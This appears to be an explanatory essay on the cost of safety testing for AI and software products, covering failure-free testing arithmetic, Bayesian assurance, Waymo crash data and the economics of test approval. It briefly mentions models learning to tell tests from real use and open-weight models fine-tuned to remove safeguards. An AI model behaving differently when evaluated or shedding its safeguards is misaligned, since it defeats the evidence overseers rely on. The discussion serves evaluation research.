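# When the testing needed for safety assurance costs more than the product is worth

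## What it means for safety testing to cost more than a product is worth

For some products, the testing needed to show they are safe costs more than the product will ever bring in. This has long been a problem for rare-disease drugs, which have few buyers, and for aircraft control software. It takes a new form in artificial intelligence, because a small firm can now build a specialist product on top of a general AI model in weeks, but checking the product can take as long as before.

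Suppose a five-person firm adapts a general AI model for inspectors of cable cars and ski lifts, a market of a few hundred specialists. The tool reads photographs and maintenance records of a steel rope and advises whether the rope can stay in service for another season. Inspectors like it and would pay a modest subscription. But a wrong answer could leave passengers hanging from a failing rope, so a careful buyer wants to know how often the tool approves a rope it should reject. To find out, the firm would have to gather records of ropes that were later cut open to establish their true condition, pay experienced inspectors to grade the tool's answers, and collect enough dangerous cases to measure a rare error. This testing would cost more than the firm expects to earn from the tool over its lifetime.

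Published tests of the underlying model are not much help. *Context-Aware Pre-Deployment Evaluation of AI Systems* (2026) compared six models on the messages of Nigerian banks and payment firms, and found failures that general safety benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) are not designed to detect. One well-regarded model wrongly flagged most of the legitimate bank messages. Specialist tests like this can be inexpensive to run. The fees for all six models came to less than $2.50, though that excludes the labour of building the test. But the rope inspectors need to show that a dangerous failure is rare, which takes far more examples than showing that a model fails often.

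### Assurance, evaluation and two kinds of value

Safety assurance means justified confidence, backed by evidence others can inspect, that a product is safe enough for a stated use. The developer's own conviction does not count, because nobody else can examine it. Assurance also applies only to a specific use and operating environment. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) adopts older safety-critical industries' requirement that a system be safe "for a given application in a given operating environment".

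The current international standard, ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2025), bases assurance on claims supported by argument and evidence. Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, divide the same structure into four parts. For the rope tool, the objective might be that it passes a condemned rope no more than once in so many thousand inspections. The scope would be certain types of rope, photographed in a certain way and also checked by a human inspector. The evidence would be test results, and the argument would explain why the ropes in the test resemble the ropes in service. Reviewers assume the system is unsafe until the argument convinces them otherwise, so the developer has to do the work and pay for it.

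An evaluation is any test or study that measures what an AI system can do or tends to do. Evaluations supply evidence, but a firm can run many of them without reaching assurance, because someone still has to argue that the results carry over to real use. The cost also depends on how much confidence the buyer wants. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, describe four levels of assurance for companies that build frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time. Auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them at the lowest level and could detect deliberate deception at the highest. The cost rises from a few hundred thousand dollars for one engagement to several million a year, on what Brundage and colleagues call a loose estimate. Calling testing unaffordable therefore means little without specifying which claim the testing was meant to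 support, and how firmly.

A product's worth can mean its private value or its social value. Its private value is what its developer can expect to earn from it, before testing costs. Its social value is its benefit to everyone, including the developer, before subtracting any harm. The rope tool's private value is the revenue from a few hundred subscriptions, minus the cost of providing them. Its social value includes the time inspectors save, the savings to operators who no longer replace ropes too early, and the benefit to skiers whose lift stays open.

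Much of the difference between the two is consumer surplus, the gap between what a product is worth to its users and what they pay. In *What is Generative AI Worth?*, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026) estimated that the benefit of AI chatbots to American users is far above what vendors earn from consumers. They asked each person in a sample whether they would give up all AI chatbots for a month in exchange for a randomly chosen sum. The answers are hypothetical, so the size of the gap is less certain than its direction. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?*, which updates the estimate, reports that the average valuation is much higher than the median. This suggests that a small number of users get far more value than most, so a product with few users may still be worth a great deal to them.

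A product's private value can also exceed its social value. *Monopolistic competition and optimum product selection* (Nocco, Ottaviano and Salto, 2017) quotes the economist Michael Spence on opposing forces. Set-up costs can keep a socially desirable product off the market because its revenue won't cover them. A new product can also take most of its customers from existing firms. If the rope tool replaced a rival's tool that was nearly as good, the firm's earnings would overstate what the product adds.

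### Why the cost weighs most on small markets

Most of the cost of safety testing does not depend on how many people buy the product. The study of the rope tool needs the same ropes and the same expert graders whether three hundred or thirty thousand inspectors subscribe. The cost depends instead on how rare an error the firm must be able to rule out.

*Monopolistic Competition and Optimum Product Diversity* (Dixit and Stiglitz, 1977) states the basic principle that a product should be made if its revenue and consumer surplus together cover its costs. A firm, however, has only the revenue to spend on those costs, including the cost of testing.

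Let *F* be the cost of the study and *n* the number of users. Let *m* be what the developer keeps from each user for as long as the study's results remain valid, and *b* the benefit to everyone, including the developer, from each user's use over the same period. The developer can pay for the study out of the product's earnings only if *n* × *m* is at least *F*, so it needs at least *F*/*m* users. The product's social value covers the study once there are *F*/*b* users. When *b* is larger than *m*, a product whose user count falls between *F*/*b* and *F*/*m* is worth more than its testing costs, but its earnings cannot cover the study. This range would disappear if the developer could charge every user exactly what the product was worth to them and nobody else benefited, because *m* would then equal *b*. Real prices are not set this way, and the lower the price is relative to the benefit,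 the wider the range becomes.

An orphan market is one too small to repay the fixed cost of the testing required to enter it. The people in it go without the product because too few others want it. Waldfogel (2007) made this argument about products in general in *The Tyranny of the Market*, against the common belief that markets will supply what any individual wants regardless of what other people prefer. According to an account of his argument at Knowledge at Wharton, the problem arises when fixed costs are large relative to market size, and a larger market, for example through trade, relieves it. Selling the rope tool in more countries would help in the same way, if each country accepted the same study.

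For AI products, the fixed cost of testing also tends to recur. Models, the software around them and users' habits keep changing, and Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. If the supplier of the general model replaces it twice a year, the five-person firm may need two studies a year, and it has to earn back the cost of each before the results are out of date. Falling AI prices have not solved this. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the cost of running benchmarks had held steady or risen while the price of a given level of performance fell steeply, and Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) describes scientific models for which a credible evaluation costs more than the training did.

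A small market leaves a firm short of evidence as well as money, because few users produce little data. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) observes that small organisations struggle to obtain independent audits partly because they have too few cases in each group of people they serve.

If society cares about the expected number of accidents, a product with few users can be held to a looser standard, which takes a cheaper study to verify. A tool that checks a thousand ropes a year can then have a higher error rate than one that checks a million. But each passenger's risk depends on the rope overhead, and is no lower because the tool has few other customers. The case for a looser standard also assumes that harm grows in proportion to the number of users, which is badly wrong when one user can cause a disaster.

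### Three situations behind one complaint

A developer who calls testing unaffordable may be describing any of three situations, and they call for different remedies.

In one case, the study costs more than the developer can earn but less than the product's social value. This is the band between *F*/*b* and *F*/*m*. The firm will not buy the study on its own, so if the law requires one, the tool never reaches the inspectors. Without that requirement, the firm's cheapest course is to sell the tool untested. The obstacle is that those who would benefit would not be the ones paying, so outside funding could in principle remove it. That funding would be well spent only if the study's result might change what somebody does. The section on when a test is worth its price works through a numerical example.

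A study can also cost more than the product's entire social value. If a public body pays for it anyway, society ends up worse off than if the tool had been left untested and unreleased, even if the tool passes, because the benefit is smaller than the cost of the study. Subsidizing the full study is therefore wasteful unless the results are useful enough for other products to make up the difference, as they might be when dozens of firms build on the same general model. The cost of the study doesn't make it acceptable to release the tool untested. That depends on the harm the tool could do, which neither its private nor its social value includes.

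Sometimes no budget could produce the evidence in time. If the dangerous kind of corrosion appears in only a handful of ropes a year worldwide, the firm cannot buy a thousand examples by spring. Frontier AI developers face a similar problem. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evidence dilemma", in which systems improve quickly while evidence about their risks emerges slowly, and an "evaluation gap", meaning that results before release do not reliably predict what happens afterwards. Models have also become more likely to distinguish a test from real use, which weakens the evidence from any test. In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues judged their highest level of assurance infeasible at the time, but thought it might be possible in late 2027 if serious investment began soon. Spending on the methods it requires may help developers certify a later system, but not one due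 for release next month.

The boundaries between the situations move when a cheaper method lowers *F* or a weaker claim allows a smaller study. The developer also benefits from a high cost estimate, which excuses it from testing. A buyer or regulator would do well to ask for the claim, the method and the price quote before accepting that a study is unaffordable.

### A low price is no evidence of low harm

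A product that earns little can still do a lot of damage, so low earnings don't show that heavy testing is out of proportion. The damage depends on what the product can do and who is in the way, not on what customers will pay for it. The passengers on the cable car are not the firm's customers. Their deaths would cost the firm money only through lawsuits and lost business, and a firm of five people can lose no more than it owns.

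A free AI model is the clearest case. Some developers publish a model's weights, the learned numbers that make it work, for anyone to download. A developer that charges nothing may earn nothing from the model, so almost any evaluation would cost more than the model is worth to the developer. Yet users can copy the model, alter it and pass it on outside the developer's sight, as *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) describes, and the gap in capability between such models and the best closed ones has narrowed considerably. According to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), users can trivially disable safety tools that come with the model, and people have already trained thousands of versions specifically to drop their safeguards. Nobody can recall weights that have spread, whereas the developer of a closed model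 can patch or withdraw it when a danger comes to light. A free model may well be more dangerous than a closed one with the same abilities, even though it has no revenue to pay for testing.

The same free model can have a large social value, particularly for researchers and companies that could not afford anything else. Private value, social value and possible harm are separate, and none reliably predicts the others. A rule that excused developers from testing whenever their revenue was small would therefore exempt some of the products that most need it. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* proposes scaling the requirements to the severity of the risk, the number of people affected, whether a decision can be undone, and how sensitive the data are, but not to revenue. It also keeps a minimum of protection for fundamental rights that high cost alone does not justify waiving.

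### What remains when nobody will pay

There are four possible responses when nobody will pay for the full study. The developer can offer partial assurance, which is evidence for a weaker, narrower or conditional claim, such as that the tool is fit to decide which ropes an inspector looks at first. A named authority can accept the risk and record its decision to go ahead even though nobody has measured the danger. Developers, users or governments can share the cost through pooled testing, in which several parties pay for one study or use its results. Or the developer can withhold the product, and the inspectors go on judging ropes as they do now.

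## How much testing a safety claim requires

The simplest way to show that a system rarely fails is to run it many times without a failure, which puts an upper bound on its failure rate. This is called failure-free testing. A short formula gives the number of runs needed, so a developer can work out whether testing a claim is feasible before spending anything.

### The failure-free rule

Suppose a system fails on each run with probability *p*, independently of the other runs. The probability that it completes *n* runs without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* is 1 in 100, the probability of 300 runs without a failure is 0.99³⁰⁰, or just under 5%. So if a system completes 300 runs without a failure, either its failure rate is below 1 in 100 or it had a run of luck with a probability of less than 5%.

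In general, claiming with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below *p* takes about 3/*p* runs without a failure. This comes from solving (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 for *n*, which gives *n* = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*). The numerator is about −3, and when *p* is small, the denominator is very close to −*p*. For 99% confidence the 3 becomes 4.6, and for 50% it becomes 0.7. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report by Kalra and Paddock, notes that the car industry sometimes settles for 50% when it tests vehicle components.

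*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) explains that 95% confidence in a bound means that, if the failure rate were above the bound, the chance of seeing no failures would be at most 5%. People often misread this as a 95% probability that the system meets the bound, which would also depend on what the assessor had reason to believe before the test.

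To pass such a test reliably, a system needs a true failure rate well below the claimed rate, *p*. If its true rate is a third of *p*, it will fail once, on average, in 3/*p* runs, and has only a 37% chance of passing. For a 90% chance, its true rate has to be about a thirtieth of *p*. A developer can plan in advance to tolerate one failure, but then needs about 4.7/*p* runs, or 6.3/*p* to tolerate two. These figures apply only if the system doesn't change during the test. If the developer repairs a fault partway through, the earlier runs count towards the repaired system only if the repair broke nothing else.

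### What the runs cost

The table prices the rule at $1.84 and at $475 a run.

| Claim, with 95% confidence | Failure-free runs | At $1.84 a run | At $475 a run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 1 failure in 100 | 300 | $552 | $142,500 |
| Fewer than 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | $5,520 | $1.4 million |
| Fewer than 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | $55,200 | $14 million |
| Fewer than 1 in 1,000,000 | 3,000,000 | $5.5 million | $1.4 billion |

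These prices are averages over two AI benchmarks, described in the section on evaluation costs. The totals are only illustrations, because neither average is a quote for a safety test. But whatever the price, a claim a hundred times stronger costs a hundred times as much to test.

Conventional software can be far cheaper to test. *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (Ashmore, 2014) describes automated testing of an in-service control algorithm at 320 cases a second on each processor core. At that speed, a 32-core machine would finish three million cases in about five minutes. Ashmore thinks that many small embedded programs would allow millions of tests, and that a few are small enough to test on every possible input.

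The ropes are the expensive part of testing the rope tool from the previous section. To claim that the tool passes fewer than 1 in 10,000 bad ropes, the firm needs to test it on 30,000 ropes known to be bad. It needs far fewer to claim that the tool makes less than one dangerous error per 10,000 inspections of all ropes, good and bad. If one rope in a hundred is bad, the tool can pass up to 1 in 100 of the bad ones without exceeding that rate, and 300 bad ropes are enough to support the claim. But the smaller test relies on an assumption about how common bad ropes are. If five in a hundred are bad on older lifts, dangerous errors there could be five times as frequent as the claim allows.

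### When the assumptions fail

The formula holds only if the runs are independent, the tests match real use and somebody notices every failure.

Test runs of an AI system can easily fail to be independent, because developers can easily produce many versions of one question. A test of 30,000 runs might consist of 300 situations, each worded 100 ways. If the wording hardly affects the answer, the developer has learned about only 300 situations, and the result supports a bound on the failure rate nearer to 1 in 100 than to 1 in 10,000. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) analyses this problem for self-driving software. An assessor needs more testing when failures occur, and more still when they occur one after another.

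A mismatch between tests and use is harder to repair. Rushby (2009), in *Software Verification and System Assurance*, requires test cases to occur with exactly the same probabilities as in real operation, and considers such testing feasible for failure rates down to about 1 in 10,000. If the inputs that cause failures are ten times as common in use as in the test, the failure rate in use could be ten times the bound, and more runs of the same test would not reveal it. Ashmore suggests testing against several plausible patterns of use, which multiplies the number of runs. This helps when testers are unsure which ordinary inputs are common, but it helps less when users search for inputs that make the system fail, or when a model can distinguish a test from real use.

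If graders catch only half of the failures, a clean record bounds the failures they can detect, and the bound on all failures is twice as high. If they miss one kind of failure altogether, the runs provide no evidence about it. Graders can also raise false alarms. A checker that wrongly flags 1 answer in 100 will produce about 300 alarms in 30,000 good runs, and a person has to investigate each one. Checking took up most of the time in Ashmore's test, even though software did it. Without the checking, each core could run about a million cases a second instead of 320. The rope tool has no such software, so the firm has to pay inspectors to check its answers.

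### One failure in a billion missions

Aviation met the limits of this kind of testing decades ago. Rushby explains that its failure-rate targets are based on a fleet's total flight hours and the number of ways its systems can fail catastrophically. A hundred planes of one type, each flying 3,000 hours a year for 33 years, accumulate about ten million flight hours. If there are a hundred possible catastrophic failures, and none should be expected during the life of the fleet, each can occur no more than about once in a billion hours.

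In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli of NASA's Langley Research Center calculated how much testing a target of this order would take. They considered a system that may fail once in a billion ten-hour missions, or once every ten billion hours on average. The expected wait for a single failure is 1,141,550 years with one copy on test, 114,155 years with 10 copies, and 114 years with 10,000. They thought the cost of such systems rarely allowed more than ten copies. One failure is also too few to estimate a rate with any precision. By the failure-free rule, the developer would need three billion missions without a failure, or about 342,000 years of testing with ten copies.

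Engineers fix bugs as they find them during testing, so the program gets better. Statisticians have built reliability growth models that use the lengthening intervals between failures to predict how reliable the program is after the latest repair. If the trend were regular enough, engineers could extrapolate it to one failure in a billion missions without testing long enough to observe that rate.

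Butler and Finelli tried this on data from six programs. In one of them, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% to less than 0.1% as testers removed the first six bugs. Butler and Finelli fitted a trend line and extended it to the failure rate that the target implies for a system handling ten inputs a second, about 3 failures in 10¹⁵ inputs. To reach that rate, engineers would have to remove 23 bugs. But they can remove a bug only after it has caused a failure, and finding the twenty-third alone would take an expected 340,000 years. Across the six programs, the expected time to find the last bug ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years, even on the generous assumption that the trend continued.

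The growth models fail because the bugs that cause frequent failures show up early, leaving those that almost never cause one. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) reports the same diminishing returns in a command and control system. After 40 failures, the system had run on test for 22 times the estimated average time to the next failure. After 130 failures, the ratio had risen to 70. The paper also cites data from large systems in which about a third of the faults would each cause an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

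Another way to avoid so much testing would be to combine several mediocre programs, but experiments have shown that their failures aren't independent. If they were, three versions that each fail once in a thousand demands would all fail together only once in a billion. Different teams make similar mistakes, and as Littlewood and Strigini point out, some inputs are harder than others, so an input that causes one version to fail is more likely to cause the next to fail.

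Butler and Finelli allow an exception for slow systems that a machine can test quickly. If a system receives one input a day in service and each input can be tested in a tenth of a second, the expected testing time falls from over a million years to 1.32 years. They did not expect this to help with flight control, which handles ten inputs a second or more. AI products are often closer to the slow systems. An inspector might consult the rope tool a few times a week, and the firm could run a thousand copies of it at once. For such a product, testing time is a smaller obstacle than the cost of the runs and the supply of realistic cases.

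### What other evidence can add

Littlewood and Strigini asked how far anyone could validate such systems by any means, including evidence from outside the test. They began with an observer who has no prior opinion of a program and has watched it run for some period without failing. They concluded that this observer should give even odds that the program will run for the same period again without failing. A thousand hours without failure therefore justify even odds of another thousand, and even odds of a billion hours would require a billion hours of failure-free testing.

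An observer who already has some confidence in the program ends up more confident after the same testing, but most of that confidence comes from what they believed beforehand. In one example, the program must have an even chance of running for a million hours without failing, but the developer can test it for only a thousand. A test with no failures is enough only if the observer already gave the program a 46% chance of lasting a million hours, which the test then raises to 50%.

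A developer's track record is also weak evidence. If all *n* products made with a method have succeeded, and nothing was known about the method beforehand, the expected chance that the next one succeeds is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). Ten successes in a row therefore leave a 1 in 12 chance that the eleventh product falls short. Combining a good record with a long clean test gives more confidence than either alone, but Littlewood and Strigini did not think it could close a gap of several orders of magnitude. As one remedy, they discuss designing the rest of the system so that the software doesn't need to be so reliable. British nuclear guidelines at the time did not allow anyone to assume that safety-critical software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands, so plants had to have separate safety mechanisms. A human inspector who also examines the rope serves the same purpose.

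Littlewood and Strigini returned to the question about twenty years later in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011) and considered their message still valid. Faster computers had made it feasible to simulate very long tests, but the doubt had shifted to whether the simulator and the automatic checker could be trusted. Their earlier paper was often cited for a fixed limit of 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 100,000, but they had meant that the limit depends on the system, the available evidence and the budget. Requirements had meanwhile become stricter. The protection system of a proposed British reactor was to fail no more than once in a billion demands, a hundred times stricter than the requirement for Sizewell B two decades earlier.

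Zhao and colleagues offer a careful way to give credit for prior evidence, called conservative Bayesian inference. Ordinary Bayesian inference needs a complete prior distribution, meaning a probability for every possible failure rate. Nobody really has one, and when a test produces no failures, the answer depends heavily on the distribution the assessor picked. In the conservative version, the assessor states only what they can defend, such as 90% confidence that the failure rate is below some target. Of all the distributions that fit this statement, the assessor then uses the one that leads to the least favourable conclusion.

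Let *θ* be the assessor's prior confidence that the failure rate is no higher than an engineering goal *ε*, and let *p* be the looser bound that the developer wants to claim. With no failures, the least favourable case puts probability *θ* on a rate of exactly *ε* and all the rest just above *p*. After *n* clean runs, the assessor's confidence that the rate is below *p* is then at least

*θ*(1 − *ε*)ⁿ / [*θ*(1 − *ε*)ⁿ + (1 − *θ*)(1 − *p*)ⁿ].

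Clean runs shrink the last term faster than the others, because *p* is larger than *ε*, and so the confidence rises.

Zhao and colleagues applied this to driverless cars. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, and the developer wants to claim that its cars are at least that safe. The failure-free rule requires 275 million miles without a death. But if the assessor is already 90% confident that the cars are a hundred times safer than human drivers, perhaps because a simple and well-verified backup system can always stop them, 69 million miles are enough for 95% confidence. Similarly, to support a claim of fewer than 1 failure in 10,000 runs, an assessor who is already 90% confident that the failure rate is a hundred times lower than that needs about 7,500 runs instead of 30,000. At $475 a run, this reduces the cost from $14 million to $3.6 million.

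So good prior evidence can cut the testing to about a quarter, which might decide whether a small firm can afford it, but a test that would have taken a million years would still take about 250,000. An assessor who starts with only 10% confidence in the goal needs 476 million miles, more than the simple rule requires. Under the formula, an assessor who starts at 95% already has the desired confidence and needs no miles at all, so a reviewer ought to examine the grounds for the prior as closely as the test. Those grounds might be a record of similar products, or formal proof, which the section on software verification covers. Clean miles, however many, cannot support a claim stronger than the engineering goal itself.

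Once failures occur, the method requires much more testing than the classical calculation. In one comparison, with 43 deaths on record, it required 79 billion miles rather than 5 billion. Tests of an earlier version also count only to a limited extent. Suppose a car has completed its 69 million miles and the developer then updates the software. If the assessor is 99% sure that the new version is no worse, the new version needs about 19 million further miles without a death. If the assessor is only 80% sure, it needs about 170 million, which is more than the original needed. A firm whose supplier replaces the underlying AI model twice a year would have to repeat this calculation each time.

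### Evidence from deployment: driverless cars

When Kalra and Paddock wrote in 2016, nobody had come close to these distances. Google's test cars had driven about 1.3 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would have needed 12.5 years to cover the 275 million miles required to put an upper bound on the death rate. Measuring the rate to within 20% would have taken the same fleet about 400 years and 8.8 billion miles, because an estimate that precise requires roughly 96 deaths. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not show by test-driving before release that their cars' death rate was low enough. Injuries and crashes are far more common than deaths, so a few million miles might be enough to test for those if the cars performed perfectly.

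Google's project later became Waymo, which opened its driverless taxi service to the public in 2020. Waymo says its cars had covered 271.3 million miles with no human driver through June 2026. It reports that they had 82% fewer crashes that injured anyone, and 95% fewer that caused serious injury or death, than human drivers on similar streets in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The cars had about 3 crashes that caused serious injury or death where human drivers would have had 58, a difference far too large to be due to chance.

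The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body, independently reached a similar result. Its *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) counts only crashes that a person would normally have reported to the police. Over about 50 million driverless miles up to 2024, Waymo's cars had 68% fewer of these crashes than human drivers and 81% fewer injury crashes. The reduction was 76% in Phoenix but only 35% in San Francisco. In Austin, where there was little data, Waymo's rate was 4% higher.

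The mileage therefore supports the claim that these cars, on city streets like those they have driven on, injure people less often than the average driver there. It does not yet show whether they cause fewer deaths. At the rate Kalra and Paddock used, human drivers would have had about three deaths over the same distance, and even with no deaths, the cars' mileage would be just short of the 275 million miles that the 95% standard requires. Waymo's comparison groups deaths with serious injuries, which are common enough to measure. The comparison also doesn't cover driving on freeways, which the human figures leave out, or in snow, which is rare in these cities. The average driver is also a modest standard, since the average includes people who are drunk or drowsy.

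The results don't apply to other companies either. *Rise of the machines*, the study behind the IIHS report, restricts its findings to the driverless vehicles it examined, and IIHS could calculate crash rates only for Waymo because no other company disclosed its driverless mileage. Even Waymo's total combines several years of driving, during which its software changed. Before releasing new software, Waymo uses a separate safety case, not these figures, to decide whether it is safe enough.

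Waymo obtained this evidence by operating the service. Its first passengers and everyone else on the road took part before the figures existed, so somebody had to approve the cars on weaker evidence. This approach suits products that many people use often and whose accidents are easy to notice. A tool that inspects 1,000 ropes a year would need 30 years to reach 30,000 inspections. Even then, the record would provide little evidence of the tool's reliability, because a bad rope that it passed may hold for years and nobody cuts the rope open to check.

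### Reliability and rare behaviour in AI models

The same arithmetic limits what evaluators can say about general AI models. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates these models, measures their "time horizon", the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. Many jobs require a much higher success rate. In a January 2026 note on the measure's limits, one of the main researchers behind the measure estimated that a 99% time horizon would require about 300 highly diverse tasks in each band of task lengths. The failure-free rule gives the same number for a failure rate of 1 in 100. The original study had about 170 tasks across all lengths, and according to the note, building tasks and timing people on them is very expensive.

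The tasks need to be diverse, because near-copies of one task would leave out the kind of task that the model fails in real use. They also have to be almost free of mistakes. If 2% of them are broken or unfairly marked, no model can score above 98%, and METR would have to report a 99% time horizon of zero for every model. To show 99.9% reliability, a developer would need about 3,000 tasks in each band, with well below 1 in 1,000 of them flawed.

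Failure-free testing takes many runs partly because it records only whether each run failed. A model that refused a dangerous request but had a 5% chance of complying counts the same as one that would never comply. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) recover some of the missing information by estimating the probability that each query produces the unwanted behaviour, even if it has not yet done so. Most of the danger in a large deployment comes from the few queries with the highest probabilities, and they find that these top probabilities rise in a regular way as the number of queries grows.

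To make a forecast, they convert each query's probability *q* into a score, −log(−log *q*), and rank the queries by score. Among the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score falls roughly along a straight line as the score rises. They fit a line to the top ten scores and extend it, which lets them estimate how dangerous the worst query in 100,000 will be from a test of 1,000.

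The researchers tested the method on several of Anthropic's Claude models, using requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they forecast the worst of 90,000 queries from a sample of 900, 86% of the forecasts came within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the sample sizes they tried, 72% of forecasts were that close. About a third of the forecasts were too low, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the queries instead of only the most dangerous few.

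This lets a developer forecast failures for about a hundred times as many queries as it tests. But the forecast may be wrong by a factor of ten or more, and it lacks the 95% guarantee of the failure-free rule. Because it rests on ten queries, a different sample can change it considerably. Jones and colleagues also assume that test queries and real ones come from the same source, and the simulated attackers in their experiments did not adapt to the model's answers. Most of the experiments used the model's probabilities for particular words. This is much cheaper than sampling thousands of answers, but a firm renting somebody else's model may not be able to do it. For such a firm, the method is most useful as a warning. A forecast of trouble is a good reason to hold a product back, but a reassuring forecast does not give the developer a bound to put in a safety claim.

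## When a test is worth its price, and to whom

The number of runs determines what a safety test costs. Whether the test is worth that much depends on what somebody would do with the result. If a developer would release its product whatever the test showed, the test cannot prevent any harm, and the money is wasted. The value of information is how much the expected outcome improves because the result can change the decision. The expected outcome is the average of all possible outcomes, weighted by probability.

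### Three cases

Suppose a product has a 5% chance of being unsafe, and a perfect test, which always reveals whether it is safe, costs $3 million. The developer would make $2 million in profit from selling the product, before paying for any test. An unsafe product still gives its users the full benefit, but it also does harm worth *H*. No real test is perfect, and a cheaper, imperfect one may be better value, as the section on partial assurance explains.

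The developer can release the product untested, test it and release it only if it passes, or withhold it. Withholding brings no benefit and no harm, so it counts as zero.

In case A, the product's social value is $2 million, all of which goes to the developer, and *H* is $20 million. Releasing the product untested brings the $2 million benefit and an expected harm of $1 million (5% of $20 million), for a net gain of $1 million. Testing first costs $3 million and gives the product a 95% chance of reaching users, so the expected benefit is $1.9 million and the net loss is $1.1 million. The best choice is to release it untested, because the test would cost $3 million to avoid an expected harm of $1 million.

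Case B is the same except that *H* is $200 million. The expected harm of an untested release rises to $10 million, for a net loss of $8 million. Testing still loses $1.1 million, because the test would catch an unsafe product before release. Both options lose money, so the best choice is to withhold the product.

In case C, *H* is again $200 million, but the social value is $7 million, of which the developer still gets only $2 million. Releasing the product untested loses $3 million. Testing gives an expected benefit of $6.65 million (95% of $7 million), or $3.65 million after subtracting the cost of the test, so the test is worth buying.

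| Case | Social value | Harm if unsafe | Release untested | Test first | Withhold | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $2m | $20m | +$1m | −$1.1m | 0 | Release untested |
| B | $2m | $200m | −$8m | −$1.1m | 0 | Withhold |
| C | $7m | $200m | −$3m | +$3.65m | 0 | Test |

The value of a test's information is the expected outcome if the test were free, minus the best expected outcome without it. In case A, a free test would raise the expected outcome from $1 million to $1.9 million, so the information is worth $0.9 million. It is worth $1.9 million in case B and $6.65 million in case C, where the alternative is to withhold the product and get nothing. The information is worth more than the test's $3 million price only in case C.

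More generally, let *V* be the social value and *p* the chance that the product is unsafe. If the product would otherwise go on sale, the information is worth *p*(*H* − *V*), because a failed test keeps the product off the market, which prevents the harm *H* but also loses the benefit *V*. If the product would otherwise stay off the market, the information is worth (1 − *p*)*V*, because a passed test lets a safe product through. Either way, the information is worth less than *V*, so a test that costs more than the product's social value is never worth buying for that product alone. A greater harm strengthens the case for withholding such a product but does not make the test worth buying.

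### How the answer moves with the risk

The best choice also depends on the 5%, which in practice is somebody's estimate.

| Case | Release untested | Test | Withhold |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Risk below 10% | Never | Risk above 10% |
| B | Risk below 1% | Never | Risk above 1% |
| C | Risk below 1.6% | Risk from 1.6% to 57% | Risk above 57% |

In case C, a rough estimate of the risk is good enough, because testing is the best choice whether the risk is 5% or 30%. If the risk were 1%, releasing the product untested would gain $5 million, compared with $3.93 million with the test. If it were 60%, the product would be so likely to fail that testing would lose $0.2 million.

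Case B leaves less room for error because the decision depends on whether the risk is above or below 1%, and a developer that wants to sell has a strong incentive to estimate it at 0.5%. A track record is little help in estimating a risk this low. Under Littlewood and Strigini's rule for judging track records, the expected chance that the next product is unsafe falls to 1% only after 98 similar products in a row have proved safe.

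### What the information is worth to the developer

In case C, a developer that pays for the test has a 95% chance of earning $2 million, so it can expect to lose $1.1 million. Everyone else can expect to gain $4.75 million. If somebody could collect the money from them, they could cover the developer's loss and still expect to gain $3.65 million.

Without a legal requirement, the developer wouldn't run the test even if it were free. It earns $2 million from an untested product whether or not the product is unsafe, so the information is worth nothing to it. Releasing the product untested loses society $3 million on average. If the law requires the test, the developer withholds the product, which avoids that loss but gives up the $3.65 million gain.

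### How strict an approval test has to be

Real tests sometimes pass a bad product by chance, so a regulator that requires one has to decide how often to allow this. *An economic theory of statistical testing* (Tetenov, 2016) derives a limit from the cost of the trial and the developer's profit from approval. Suppose a developer knows that its product is bad but would still profit from approval. Let *c* be the cost of the trial, *b* the profit from approval, and *α* the probability that a bad product passes. The developer expects to gain from running the trial if *α* × *b* is greater than *c*, so the regulator can deter it by keeping *α* below *c*/*b*.

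The regulator can use this rule without knowing how many bad products there are. *Statistical Hypothesis Testing and Private Information* (Tetenov, 2014), an earlier version of the theory, shows that the rule protects the regulator in the worst case, when nearly every potential applicant has a bad product. That case may be close to reality, because bad ideas are easy to come up with. Tetenov puts the ratio at about 15% for an average Phase III trial, the large and expensive kind that precedes a drug's approval, which is looser than the 5% that statisticians customarily use.

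The value of approval relative to the cost of testing varies widely between products, as Bates, Jordan and colleagues (2022) show in *Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing*. In their example, a trial costs $10 million, and an ineffective drug has a 5% chance of passing. If approval is worth $100 million, a company that submits a drug it knows to be ineffective can expect to lose $5 million. If approval is worth $1 billion, it can expect to gain $40 million. Suppose there are 20 ineffective drugs for every effective one, and effective drugs pass 80% of the time. If all of them enter trials, 56% of the approved drugs will be ineffective. Cutting an ineffective drug's chance of passing to 0.5% would make submitting it unprofitable again, even when approval is worth $1 billion.

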